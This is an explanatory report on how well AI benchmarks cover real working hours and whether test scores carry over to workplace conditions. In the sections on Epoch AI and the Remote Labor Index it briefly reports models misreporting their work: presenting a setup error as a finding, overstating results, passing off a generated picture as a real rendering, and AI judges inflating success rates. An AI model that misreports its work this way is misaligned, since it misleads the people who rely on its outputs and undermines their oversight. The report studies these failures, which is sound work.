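The assumption of equal durations is wrong for many jobs, and Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that it may give too little weight to rare but long "deep work". For example, a one-minute check every hour gets a count of 2,080, while a report that takes all day every Friday gets 24, even though the report takes over ten times as many hours.

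Their method lets anyone trace a time share back to the survey answers, and they also calculate each share's sampling error. They found that work is fairly concentrated. The median occupation has 19 tasks, and the top three account for about 31% of the work on average, compared with 16% if all 19 had equal shares. As a check, they found that occupations whose work is concentrated in fewer tasks tend to pay more, by about 6% per standard deviation of concentration, and that other common ways of weighting tasks do not show this pattern. This suggests that the shares contain real information about jobs, but it doesn't show that they match the hours people actually work.

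The two methods give different answers about which tasks take up the most time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared task rankings by their estimated time shares and by O\*NET's frequency ratings, and found a statistically significant relationship in only 131 of 876 occupations. In those occupations the average τ was about −0.32, so more frequent tasks tended to take up less of the day, probably because they tend to be quick. A combination of frequency and importance ratings matched the estimated time shares more closely than either rating alone.

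### How time shares change exposure

By the usual count, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, including writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take only 16% of the therapist's working time. If AI halved the time for every exposed task, a therapist with a 40-hour week would save 3.2 hours, not the 8.8 hours expected if those tasks took 44% of the time.

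Actuaries show the opposite pattern. Only 37% of their tasks are exposed, but these include analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which by the same estimates fill 89% of their time. Negotiating terms, explaining contract changes to customers and testifying before public agencies are not exposed and take up little of their time.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
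|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

The task shares in the table count core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones, as Eloundou and colleagues did, but the exposure labels come from a newer version of their rubric. Weighting by time lowers exposure for most occupations and raises it for those that were already the most exposed, because the exposed tasks in most jobs are quick administrative ones, while in analytical jobs they are long research, modelling or writing tasks.

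Weighting by time also changes 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed. Nine of the 11 that leave the list are clerical, sales or customer service jobs, such as telemarketers and travel agents. Their replacements include actuaries, economists, statisticians and creative writers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that more exposed tasks, such as updating a record or answering a question, take less time than work that involves judgment or dealing with people.

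That explanation fits only seven of the 11. Time weights raise the exposed share for the other four, which are bookkeeping clerks, brokerage clerks, desktop publishers and information security engineers. These four left the list because exposure rose even more in other occupations, which raised the share needed for a place in the top 25 from 73% to 87%. The estimate for bookkeepers went up, but someone who read only the two lists might conclude that it went down.

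The design of the linear program may also have contributed to the shift from clerical to analytical jobs. The limit of seven occurrences a day reduces the time assigned to short, constantly repeated tasks, which are common in clerical work. The main objective gives any spare time to the longest task, which in an analytical job is often research or drafting that AI could speed up. The researchers repeated the analysis with the objective that spreads time more evenly and found that the overall distribution of exposure barely changed. But the distribution can stay the same even if the figures for individual occupations change, so this doesn't show that the 91% for judicial law clerks is reliable.

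Who counts as exposed also depends on choices other than time shares. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks with seven language models and compared the results with the 2023 labels. The largest difference came from how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. On their main index, fewer workers were exposed than under the 2023 labels when these tasks got half credit, as in the beta measure of Eloundou and colleagues, and more were exposed when they got none. They say no data can settle this choice, so even perfect records of working time would leave room for disagreement about exposure. Coverage is simpler in this respect because it depends on which tests exist.

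### Mercor's benchmark map

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives the most direct estimate of how many working hours benchmarks cover. The company selected 29 benchmarks and used a language model to match their prompts to O\*NET task statements, a method it adapted from Wang and colleagues. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. Mercor then used the time shares from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues to convert tasks into hours.

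By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. These tasks belong to 208 of the 923 occupations, or 23%. Mercor estimates that about 90% of US working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage, which leaves about 10% with coverage. The share covered therefore depends on whether the unit is tasks, occupations or hours. The share of hours is higher than the share of tasks because the covered tasks take more time than average, are done by more people, or both.

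Even the 208 occupations have mostly thin coverage. They average between four and five covered tasks each, while a typical occupation has about twenty. One covered task is enough for an occupation to count, so the coverage of job families looks better than it is:

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Occupations in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 | 36 |
| Legal | 5 | 7 |
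| Business and financial | 33 | 48 |
| Office and administrative support | 21 | 51 |
| Management | 21 | 56 |
| Education and library | 9 | 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 | 89 |

Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations. A task is more likely to be covered if its occupation has a large wage bill, so benchmark designers seem to have started with the largest markets. For example, the benchmarks test many of lawyers' exposed tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed. Mercor concludes that smaller, middle-income office jobs are missed most often.

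The choice of benchmarks has a large effect on these figures. Except for its own benchmarks, Mercor included only those with at least 25 public tasks, so tests that AI companies keep private don't count. It also left out tests that ask only for an answer or advice, which make up much of the existing testing in some fields. It limited the number of benchmarks per job family, mainly because so many test software engineering, and accepts that this understates coverage in the most heavily tested fields. Any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor says it can't put a limit on this error and calls the results provisional.

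Mercor also excluded benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved. A task may therefore appear uncovered on the map either because nobody has tested it or because models already do it so well that the test is no longer useful. The 90% figure includes both kinds of task, although they have opposite implications for an employer.

Other features of the method make coverage look higher. The task "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses" includes a wide range of work, but five prompts about data protection law would be enough to count all of it as covered. The language model could also match a single prompt to any number of tasks. Mercor compared the model's labels with those of human experts, but only for its own benchmarks.

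Much of the uncovered time in Mercor's headline figure goes to work that no office benchmark would be expected to test, such as cooking, nursing and construction. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that about 45% of all labour input is work not exposed to language models. If all of the covered 10% fell within the other 55%, benchmarks would cover about 18% of the time spent on exposed work. This rough calculation mixes two ways of estimating hours, but it suggests that low coverage isn't just a result of counting physical jobs.

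The 10% estimate also depends on the time shares used. Agent benchmarks tend to involve long analysis or drafting tasks, which the linear program assigns a lot of time. If the shares were based only on frequency, these tasks would count for less, and coverage would probably be lower.

Mercor sells data to AI developers, so it also stands to gain from finding gaps that they would pay to fill. The company was valued at $10 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mercor writes that it hopes to help fill the gaps. But it publishes its selection rules and describes how they lower its estimates, so readers can judge the result without trusting the company. The broad finding also agrees with the imbalance that Wang and colleagues found in a different set of benchmarks, though the exact figure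 of 90% has much less support.

### Tasks missing from O\*NET

Mercor's map can contain only tasks listed in O\*NET. If workers spend time on unlisted tasks, the map can't show any benchmark covering that time, and the linear program assigns those hours to listed tasks.

Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) interviewed workers to study how much standard occupation lists leave out, and reported the results in *TaskNet*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how they used an automated interview system to ask 132 people in six occupations about their everyday work. The interviews produced 2,726 task descriptions, about 21 per person. The researchers combined these into 202 task statements, which O\*NET's analysts accepted, though not all of them have necessarily entered the database.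 Another 318 workers in the same occupations then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. O\*NET lists only 118 tasks for these six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*, but the number of missing tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. A more useful test compared both lists with tasks described by workers whose interviews had not gone into TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of those tasks, and O\*NET covered 79%.

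O\*NET missed about a fifth of what workers said they did, or roughly four of the 21 tasks an average worker described. TaskNet still missed about a tenth. The gap was much smaller for the activities in employers' job advertisements, of which TaskNet matched 72.5% and O\*NET 70.2%. Either employers don't think to advertise TaskNet's additional tasks, or workers and employers describe the same job differently.

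TaskNet, in turn, matched only 75% of O\*NET's 118 entries, so about thirty tasks on the official list did not come up in the interviews in any recognisable form. Some may be out of date, rare, or so routine that nobody thought to mention them. About 22 interviews per occupation could easily miss a task that only a few workers do.

In a research post described by EconoTimes, Mercor attributed five of the new or changed tasks to the spread of AI, including designing prompts, evaluating AI systems and reviewing legal material written by AI. A task list that left out this reviewing would include the time AI saves on drafting contracts but not the time lawyers spend checking them.

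When the researchers estimated exposure with the new lists, it rose in some cases and fell in others, so missing tasks don't bias exposure in one consistent direction, at least in these six occupations. Nobody has shown that the other 917 have gaps of a similar size. The study also didn't measure time, so the fifth of reported tasks that O\*NET missed could take up half the working week or a few minutes of it.

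### Variation between workers, and time without tasks

All these estimates describe an average worker in an occupation, and few actual workers may resemble that average. If half of an occupation's workers spend all day with clients and the other half never meet one, the average is half a day with clients. Nestoriak and Oh (2026), in *Work from Home*, used task descriptions from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey and found meaningful variation between jobs within the same occupation, which they note many other data sources can't capture. Bick and colleagues found similar variation in the use of AI. An employer who wants to know how much of one team's week a benchmark covers would therefore learn little from the national average.

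Variation between workers can also bias the estimate of average time spent on a task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues multiply average frequency by average duration, which gives the right answer only if frequency and duration are uncorrelated across workers. Suppose one insurance clerk handles ten claims a day at 30 minutes each, and another handles four at 75 minutes each. Both spend five hours on claims, but multiplying their average of seven claims by their average of 52.5 minutes gives more than six hours. The researchers acknowledge that faster workers may take on more of a task, but they have no data on how often this happens.

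The linear program also can't detect idle time, because it divides the whole seven-hour daily budget among the listed tasks. If a worker waits two hours for a delivery or an approval, the program adds those two hours to other tasks. The remaining hour of an eight-hour day has to cover lunch, breaks, commuting and every unlisted task, which is not much if O\*NET misses a fifth of what people report doing.

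Suppose someone spends only five hours a day on listed tasks, including one hour on drafting. Even if the program gets the proportions right, it scales the total up to seven hours and assigns 1.4 of them to drafting. An AI that halved the drafting time would then appear to save 42 minutes a day but would actually save 30. Mercor's 10% is also a share of time spent on listed tasks, so if part of the paid day goes to unlisted work or waiting, benchmarks cover less than 10% of the paid day.

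The program also has to assign each minute to a single task, even when someone does two at once. The American Time Use Survey has much the same limitation, so it can't be used to correct the estimates for this.

### What data would settle the question

No one has yet observed how workers in most occupations divide their hours among O\*NET's tasks. Larger samples of the existing data wouldn't fix this. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) criticises O\*NET for infrequent updates and small survey samples, and presents open-source tools that extract similar information from online job advertisements. These data are more current and far more plentiful, but advertisements list a job's tasks without giving the time each one takes.

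Researchers could measure time directly by messaging workers at random moments of the working day and asking what they are doing. Workers would choose from a list of tasks, with extra options for waiting, doing nothing in particular and doing work not listed. The share of answers in which workers choose a task estimates the share of working time spent on it, so no one has to remember or guess a duration. For a task that takes 10% of working time, about 385 independent answers would give a margin of error of three percentage points. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so a real study would need more answers, perhaps from several days of messages to a hundred people in each occupation.

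Doing this for all 923 occupations would be expensive, since it would take over 90,000 participants, about fifteen times as many as the American Time Use Survey interviewed in 2025. But a study could start with a few occupations for which the methods give very different answers. If customer service representatives spent most of the day on short, repeated enquiries, frequency would be the better guide for that kind of job, and the linear program's limit of seven occurrences would be a serious flaw. If judicial law clerks spent nine-tenths of their time on a few long research and drafting tasks, that would support the linear program.

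The study would also have to record how often each person does a task and how long it takes, so that researchers could check whether faster workers do it more often. It would need several employers in each occupation and several workers at each employer, to separate differences between workers from differences between workplaces. Computer logs could supply exact times for some digital tasks, but researchers couldn't tell from a log whether someone with a document open was thinking about it or away from their desk.

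## Whether success on test tasks carries over to real working conditions

Even if benchmarks covered every hour of a job, they would mostly test it as packaged tasks, with the materials and the goal provided. The same model may do worse when it has to find or work these out itself. Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work, the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs have tested it on freelance projects, and METR has tested it on software that other people have to maintain.

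### What packaging removes from a task

Suppose the head of human resources at a hospital asks an analyst to find out why so many nurses are leaving. A benchmark version might supply 300 exit interviews, ask what share of the nurses gave each of six reasons, and mark the answer against a key. Whoever wrote that item has already done, or left out, five parts of the analyst's work:

- Finding the context. The analyst has to learn that the exit interviews exist, get permission to read them, and notice that one ward stopped holding them in March.
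- Settling an unclear goal. "So many" could mean more than last year or more than at other hospitals, and the head may mainly want a case for higher pay.
- Meeting unstated standards. The hospital never publishes figures for groups of fewer than five people, but nobody mentions this because the whole department knows it.
- Using feedback from others. A ward manager reads the draft and explains that nurses often write "family reasons" to avoid complaining about a supervisor.
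- Fitting the result into later work. The head will put the chart in a board paper and a colleague will update it next year, so both need a file they can edit.

A model could calculate all six percentages correctly and still be unable to do any of this. Even small changes in how a task is presented can affect performance. GPT-5, for example, did worse on GDPval when the prompts were shortened.

Packaging work as a test task can also make it harder by removing help. The accountants in Mercor's test, for example, couldn't ask colleagues. A test score can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the same work would go in an office.

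### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI several tasks from Ho's own job. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, they included rebuilding the web interface of an economic model and moving an article from Google Docs to a newsletter and a website. A task counted as done only if Ho would want to use the result, and the AI failed them all. It moved part of the article but had trouble with the footnotes. Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI would be able to do that whole task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

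Epoch AI then turned the idea into a series, the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the series. For the October report, staff gave six models 11 tasks based on the organisation's regular work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

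Staff graded the results by hand, using a rubric of the points they would judge a colleague's work on. The score is the share of those points the output met, and 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that 65% of the rubric may be less than 65% of the difficulty, because the models may have met the easier points.

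*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six more models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

| Model | Report | Average score on Epoch AI's tasks | Epoch Capabilities Index |
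|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% | 166 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% | about the same as Fable 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% | 174 |

The index values for October come from Mantell and Stewart, and the figure of 174 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in early November, so values from different months may not be comparable. Even within each month, though, the index was a poor guide to the difference between the two leading models. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index, but the models did equally well on Epoch AI's work. In November, their index scores were roughly level, but one model did much better on the work.

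One possible reason is that two models with different strengths can have the same overall index score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found this with the earlier pair. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering. Epoch AI's tasks involve a lot of building, designing and writing, and very little theorem proving. A model whose index score depended on mathematics would therefore do worse on these tasks than the index suggests.

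Chance could also explain part of the gap. If the November report used about 11 tasks, as the October one did, a lead of 47 points on four of them and a tie on the other seven would produce a 17-point difference in the average. With one attempt per task, a model can lose most of the points for a task through a single bad early decision.

### How the models failed at Epoch AI

In October the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer what Epoch AI wanted. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trouble even with the clearly defined tasks.

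One of the open-ended tasks was a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set these models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who saw this many missing answers would normally suspect the setup first. The instructions could have warned against this mistake only if someone had foreseen it.

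The graphic design task depended on unstated standards. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but its graph was too crowded for readers to follow easily. A staff designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The November failures were similar. According to Hong, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Models did best in data centre research, where two Claude models met the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor, but not the standard it would expect of an employee.

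A model that can't identify the better of two pieces of work can't detect when its own needs revision. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a related problem in a test with a clear goal. They asked models to invent a training technique that matched one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups overstated the results.

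Epoch AI's reports are limited as evidence about jobs in general because the tasks come from one small research organisation, whose work is more open-ended than most office work. The standard is also very demanding for a single attempt. A new employee with the same background material could ask a colleague what the chart was for, and would usually get comments on a first draft. Neither report includes a score for a new employee under the models' conditions, so some of the 18 points Fable 5.2 missed may be due to conditions under which people would fail too.

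Testers also change the set of tasks as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. This is one of the few documented cases of a model meeting a workplace's own standard and then taking over some of the work. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the remaining tasks will understate progress.

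### Whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale Labs, part of a company that supplies AI training data, built it from projects that freelancers had been paid to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and was worth $600.

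Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants an existing engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape, with a 3D model and realistic images in two colours of gold. In another, the client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input file is a recorded voiceover.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The latest scores, from July 2026, are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

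| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026) both report 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current rate is probably higher.

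A rise from 6 projects to 38 is far too large to be chance, but not all of it is due to better models, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the agents' working conditions. The newer agents had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when needed. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. This partly replaces the feedback that packaging removes, and the Center found that it improved the results. An employer can set up the same arrangement, so the gain is real, but the scores don't show how much Fable 5 would have achieved under the 2025 conditions.

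Most of the work still fell short. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude on close inspection. For an architecture project that asked for a floor plan and images of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model, then made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A client who saw only the picture might have paid for it. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the earliest agents' failures involved work below professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

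The 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index and Fable 5.2's 82% at Epoch AI are closer than they look because they measure different things. The Remote Labor Index counts a project only if the whole result is acceptable, while Epoch AI's average includes partial credit. If a project has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would succeed on 36% of projects, and at 99%, on 82%. Clients rarely accept work that meets only four-fifths of their requirements, so an agent can get much better at meeting individual requirements before it completes many more projects. After that, a few more points of accuracy can raise its success rate quickly.

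Cost also affects what an automation rate means for a client. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Spending the full amount on all 240 projects would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 acceptable results, compared with an average of $600 for a professional. The true cost was lower because most projects finished within the limit, but a client would also have to work out which 38 results were acceptable.

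### Why people still have to judge the results

Finding the good results is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted it until its verdicts on four older agents matched the human average of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
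|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but estimated their success rates at more than twice the true level. According to the Center for AI Safety, judging a project takes the same skill with professional software as doing the work, and agents lack that skill. For instance, the judge would have had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake.

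A cheap automated grader would have put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times its real value, and the error appeared only with the newer models. If models' ability to make work look finished improves faster than graders' ability to inspect it, automatic scores will rise faster than the usefulness of the work.

Project length is not the main source of difficulty for AI on the Remote Labor Index, where success stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. Mertens and colleagues found that success declined only gently with length on their written tasks. Both results suggest that, outside technical work, hours are a poor measure of how hard a task is for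 AI.

Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. The model makes a long series of decisions in each run without help, but the goal never changes and the game shows the result of every move. The same model met only 65% of the requirements on Epoch AI's tasks, where it had to work out what a good result would be.

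### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

Programming has better automatic tests than almost any other field, so it is a good place to check whether people accept work that passes. SWE-bench counts a bug fix as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. In practice, a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, also reads the fix and decides whether to add it to the project.

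METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the SWE-bench tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Some broke other parts of the program or didn't fully solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which would make the code harder to change later. Automated tests can catch broken or incomplete fixes if someone has written the right test, but they rarely measure code quality.

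Maintainers also rejected some human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, so AI code should be compared with the acceptance rate for human code, not with 100%. The models also had only one attempt. A human contributor can revise a rejected fix in response to comments and resubmit it, and a model might succeed in the same way. METR therefore didn't treat the rejections as proof of a limit on what the models could do. The rejections do show that a SWE-bench score overstates how much code a project could use as delivered.

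### METR's trials with experienced developers

Reviewing finished code doesn't show whether AI saves its users time. In 2025 METR tested this with a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, though they had expected it to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had.

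This trial kept all five parts of a task that packaging removes. The developers chose the tasks, knew the unwritten conventions and had to produce code that their projects would accept. Their experience also left AI less to contribute, because they often already knew the solution and would have had to explain a large, complicated project to the model. A newcomer to the same code might have saved time with AI. The tools date from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how fast developers would be with current models.

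By 2026 many developers didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI, a problem that METR's first trial had largely avoided. Some declined to take part in the follow-up, and some participants held back the tasks for which they most wanted to use AI. The results now pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable and decided to change the design.

A trial can miss a large speedup if developers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take four hours each without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial finds no effect.

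Developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they find it useful, but the 2025 trial showed that people can misjudge how much time it saves them. A fair test now needs either a way to pay or persuade people to include all of their tasks, or a comparison that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. The title of METR's broader review in November 2026, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes model capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

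### A lasting gap or a delay

All of these studies found that models do worse under realistic conditions than their benchmark scores suggest. People disagree about whether this gap will last. Some think it will, because work involves things that packaged tests can't include, so models trained and selected on those tests will keep falling short. Others think real work is just harder than the tests, and that newer models will be able to do it a year or two after models pass the tests.

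The best evidence for a delay is how fast the results have changed. The top rate on the Remote Labor Index was near zero in October 2025 and had risen about sixfold by the following July. AI failed all of Ho's tasks in February, but by October the leading models met about two-thirds of the requirements on similar work. In the ORGWorld test, agents spend a simulated nine-hour working day handling changing responsibilities under an organisation's rules, without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Fable 5.2's result suggests that managing a changing workday is not beyond this kind of AI.

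Other results are more consistent with a lasting gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher on Epoch AI's tasks in November than GPT-6 Astra had in October, so a newer version doesn't automatically bring better work. Epoch AI's researchers also found models preferring their own weaker output, Owen and Bye found models overstating their results, and the Center for AI Safety found agents too optimistic about their work and AI judges too generous. These are all failures of judgment, and training against automatic graders may do little to correct them if the graders have the same weakness.

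Even realistic tests still use tasks that are partly simplified for the test. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for even high scores to show that AI could take over a profession. The Remote Labor Index, for example, uses freelance projects, which are unusually tidy because the client had to write a brief that a stranger could follow. A 90% score would show employers that AI can do work they can describe in full to an outsider, but much of an employee's week isn't like that.

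In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, though it still falls well behind in important areas. Its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Mollick also points out that a definition based on computer tasks leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

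For work that someone can specify completely, the evidence on balance suggests that success on test tasks carries over to real work after a delay, since scores on whole projects have risen quickly from almost nothing. For open-ended work, the record is too short to tell. Epoch AI's two reports are about six weeks apart, and one company's model improved sharply between them while another's didn't.

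### A repeated measurement that could settle it

To learn whether models' success in real working conditions just lags behind their success on test tasks or whether the gap lasts, researchers would need two versions of the same tasks. One would include the context, the goal and the standards. The other would give the model only what an employee gets, such as a short message from a manager and access to the files and colleagues. The same people would grade both versions without knowing who or what had done the work, and researchers would repeat the test every few months with the best models.

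If realistic performance simply lags behind, the score on the realistic version at time *t* should match the earlier score on the packaged version:

*r*(*t*) = *p*(*t* − *d*)

Here *p* is the packaged score, *r* is the realistic score and *d* is the delay. The table shows invented results for a one-round delay and for a lasting gap.

| Round | Packaged version | Realistic version, one-round delay | Realistic version, lasting gap |
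|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 85% | 70% | 52% |
| 4 | 95% | 85% | 54% |

The number of months the realistic score takes to reach a level the packaged score has already reached is more informative than the gap between the two scores at any one time. If that delay stays at about six months for scores of 50%, 70% and 85%, an employer can use today's packaged scores to plan for next year. If the delay grows at each level, or the realistic score stops rising, packaged scores will become steadily less useful as a forecast. The results would look nearly the same in either case after two rounds, so it takes a third and fourth round to tell them apart.

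The tasks would have to stay the same from round to round, including the ones that models have mastered, and stay private so that developers couldn't train on them. The researchers would also need to rerun an older model with each new set of tools, to tell whether gains came from better models or better working conditions. Professionals should do both versions too, because some of the drop may come from missing information that anyone would need to do the task.

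Researchers could then find the cause of any remaining gap by restoring one missing part at a time. In the hospital example, one group of attempts would get the exit interviews but no explanation of the goal, and another would get the goal but have to find the interviews. If supplying the interviews closed most of the gap, the hospital could fix the problem by giving the model better access to its records. If models still failed when given the interviews, the goal and the written standards, but succeeded after a ward manager commented on the draft, the hospital would have to keep paying for the ward manager's time.

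## How much of the working day is coordination and judgment, and what AI does to it

In the hospital example, the ward manager's comments on the draft are coordination, and working out what the head of human resources wants is judgment. Packaged tests leave out both. How much this matters depends on how much of the working day coordination and judgment fill, which official time-use surveys don't record. Researchers have measured parts of this time in a few occupations by logging people's computers, following them at work or asking them to write down how they spent their time.

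### Working days of developers, doctors and office staff

For *The Work Life of Developers* (2018), Meyer, Barton and colleagues installed monitoring software on the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies, for an average of 11 working days each. The software logged the active window every ten seconds, and an hourly pop-up form prompted developers to report what they had been doing. Coding took 21.0% of the recorded time, and collaboration (e-mail, planned meetings and informal conversations) took 24.4%.

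The developers' days were also fragmented. Apart from planned meetings, they stayed with one activity for two minutes or less on average before switching. They left the keyboard two or three times an hour, for about four minutes each time. Meyer and colleagues assume that many of these breaks were interruptions, such as a colleague's question, but some were probably pauses to read or think. Developers also differed widely. Two people at one company spent less than a minute a day on e-mail, while the others averaged 74 minutes.

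Newer figures for developers come from surveys, which are less precise than a log. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 to recall their hours over the previous five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the time, coding 11% and debugging 9%. These appear to be medians, so the 16 activities surveyed don't add up to 100%. Only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, which ran during a security drive at Microsoft. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) gave much higher estimates for technical work: 29% for writing code, 14% for debugging and 10% for running tests, with 17% for meetings.

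Researchers usually measure how doctors spend their time by observing them. In *Time is of the essence* (Leafloor, Liu and colleagues, 2017), one person shadowed hospital doctors in training for 516 hours and recorded what they did from a list of 89 activities. Direct patient care took 22% of the time and communication 19%. The observer recorded 17,714 events, or about one every 1¾ minutes, so these doctors' days were about as broken up as the developers'. *Participant observation of time allocation, direct patient contact and simultaneous activities* (2009) found that hospital physicians did more than one thing at once for about a fifth of their working time.

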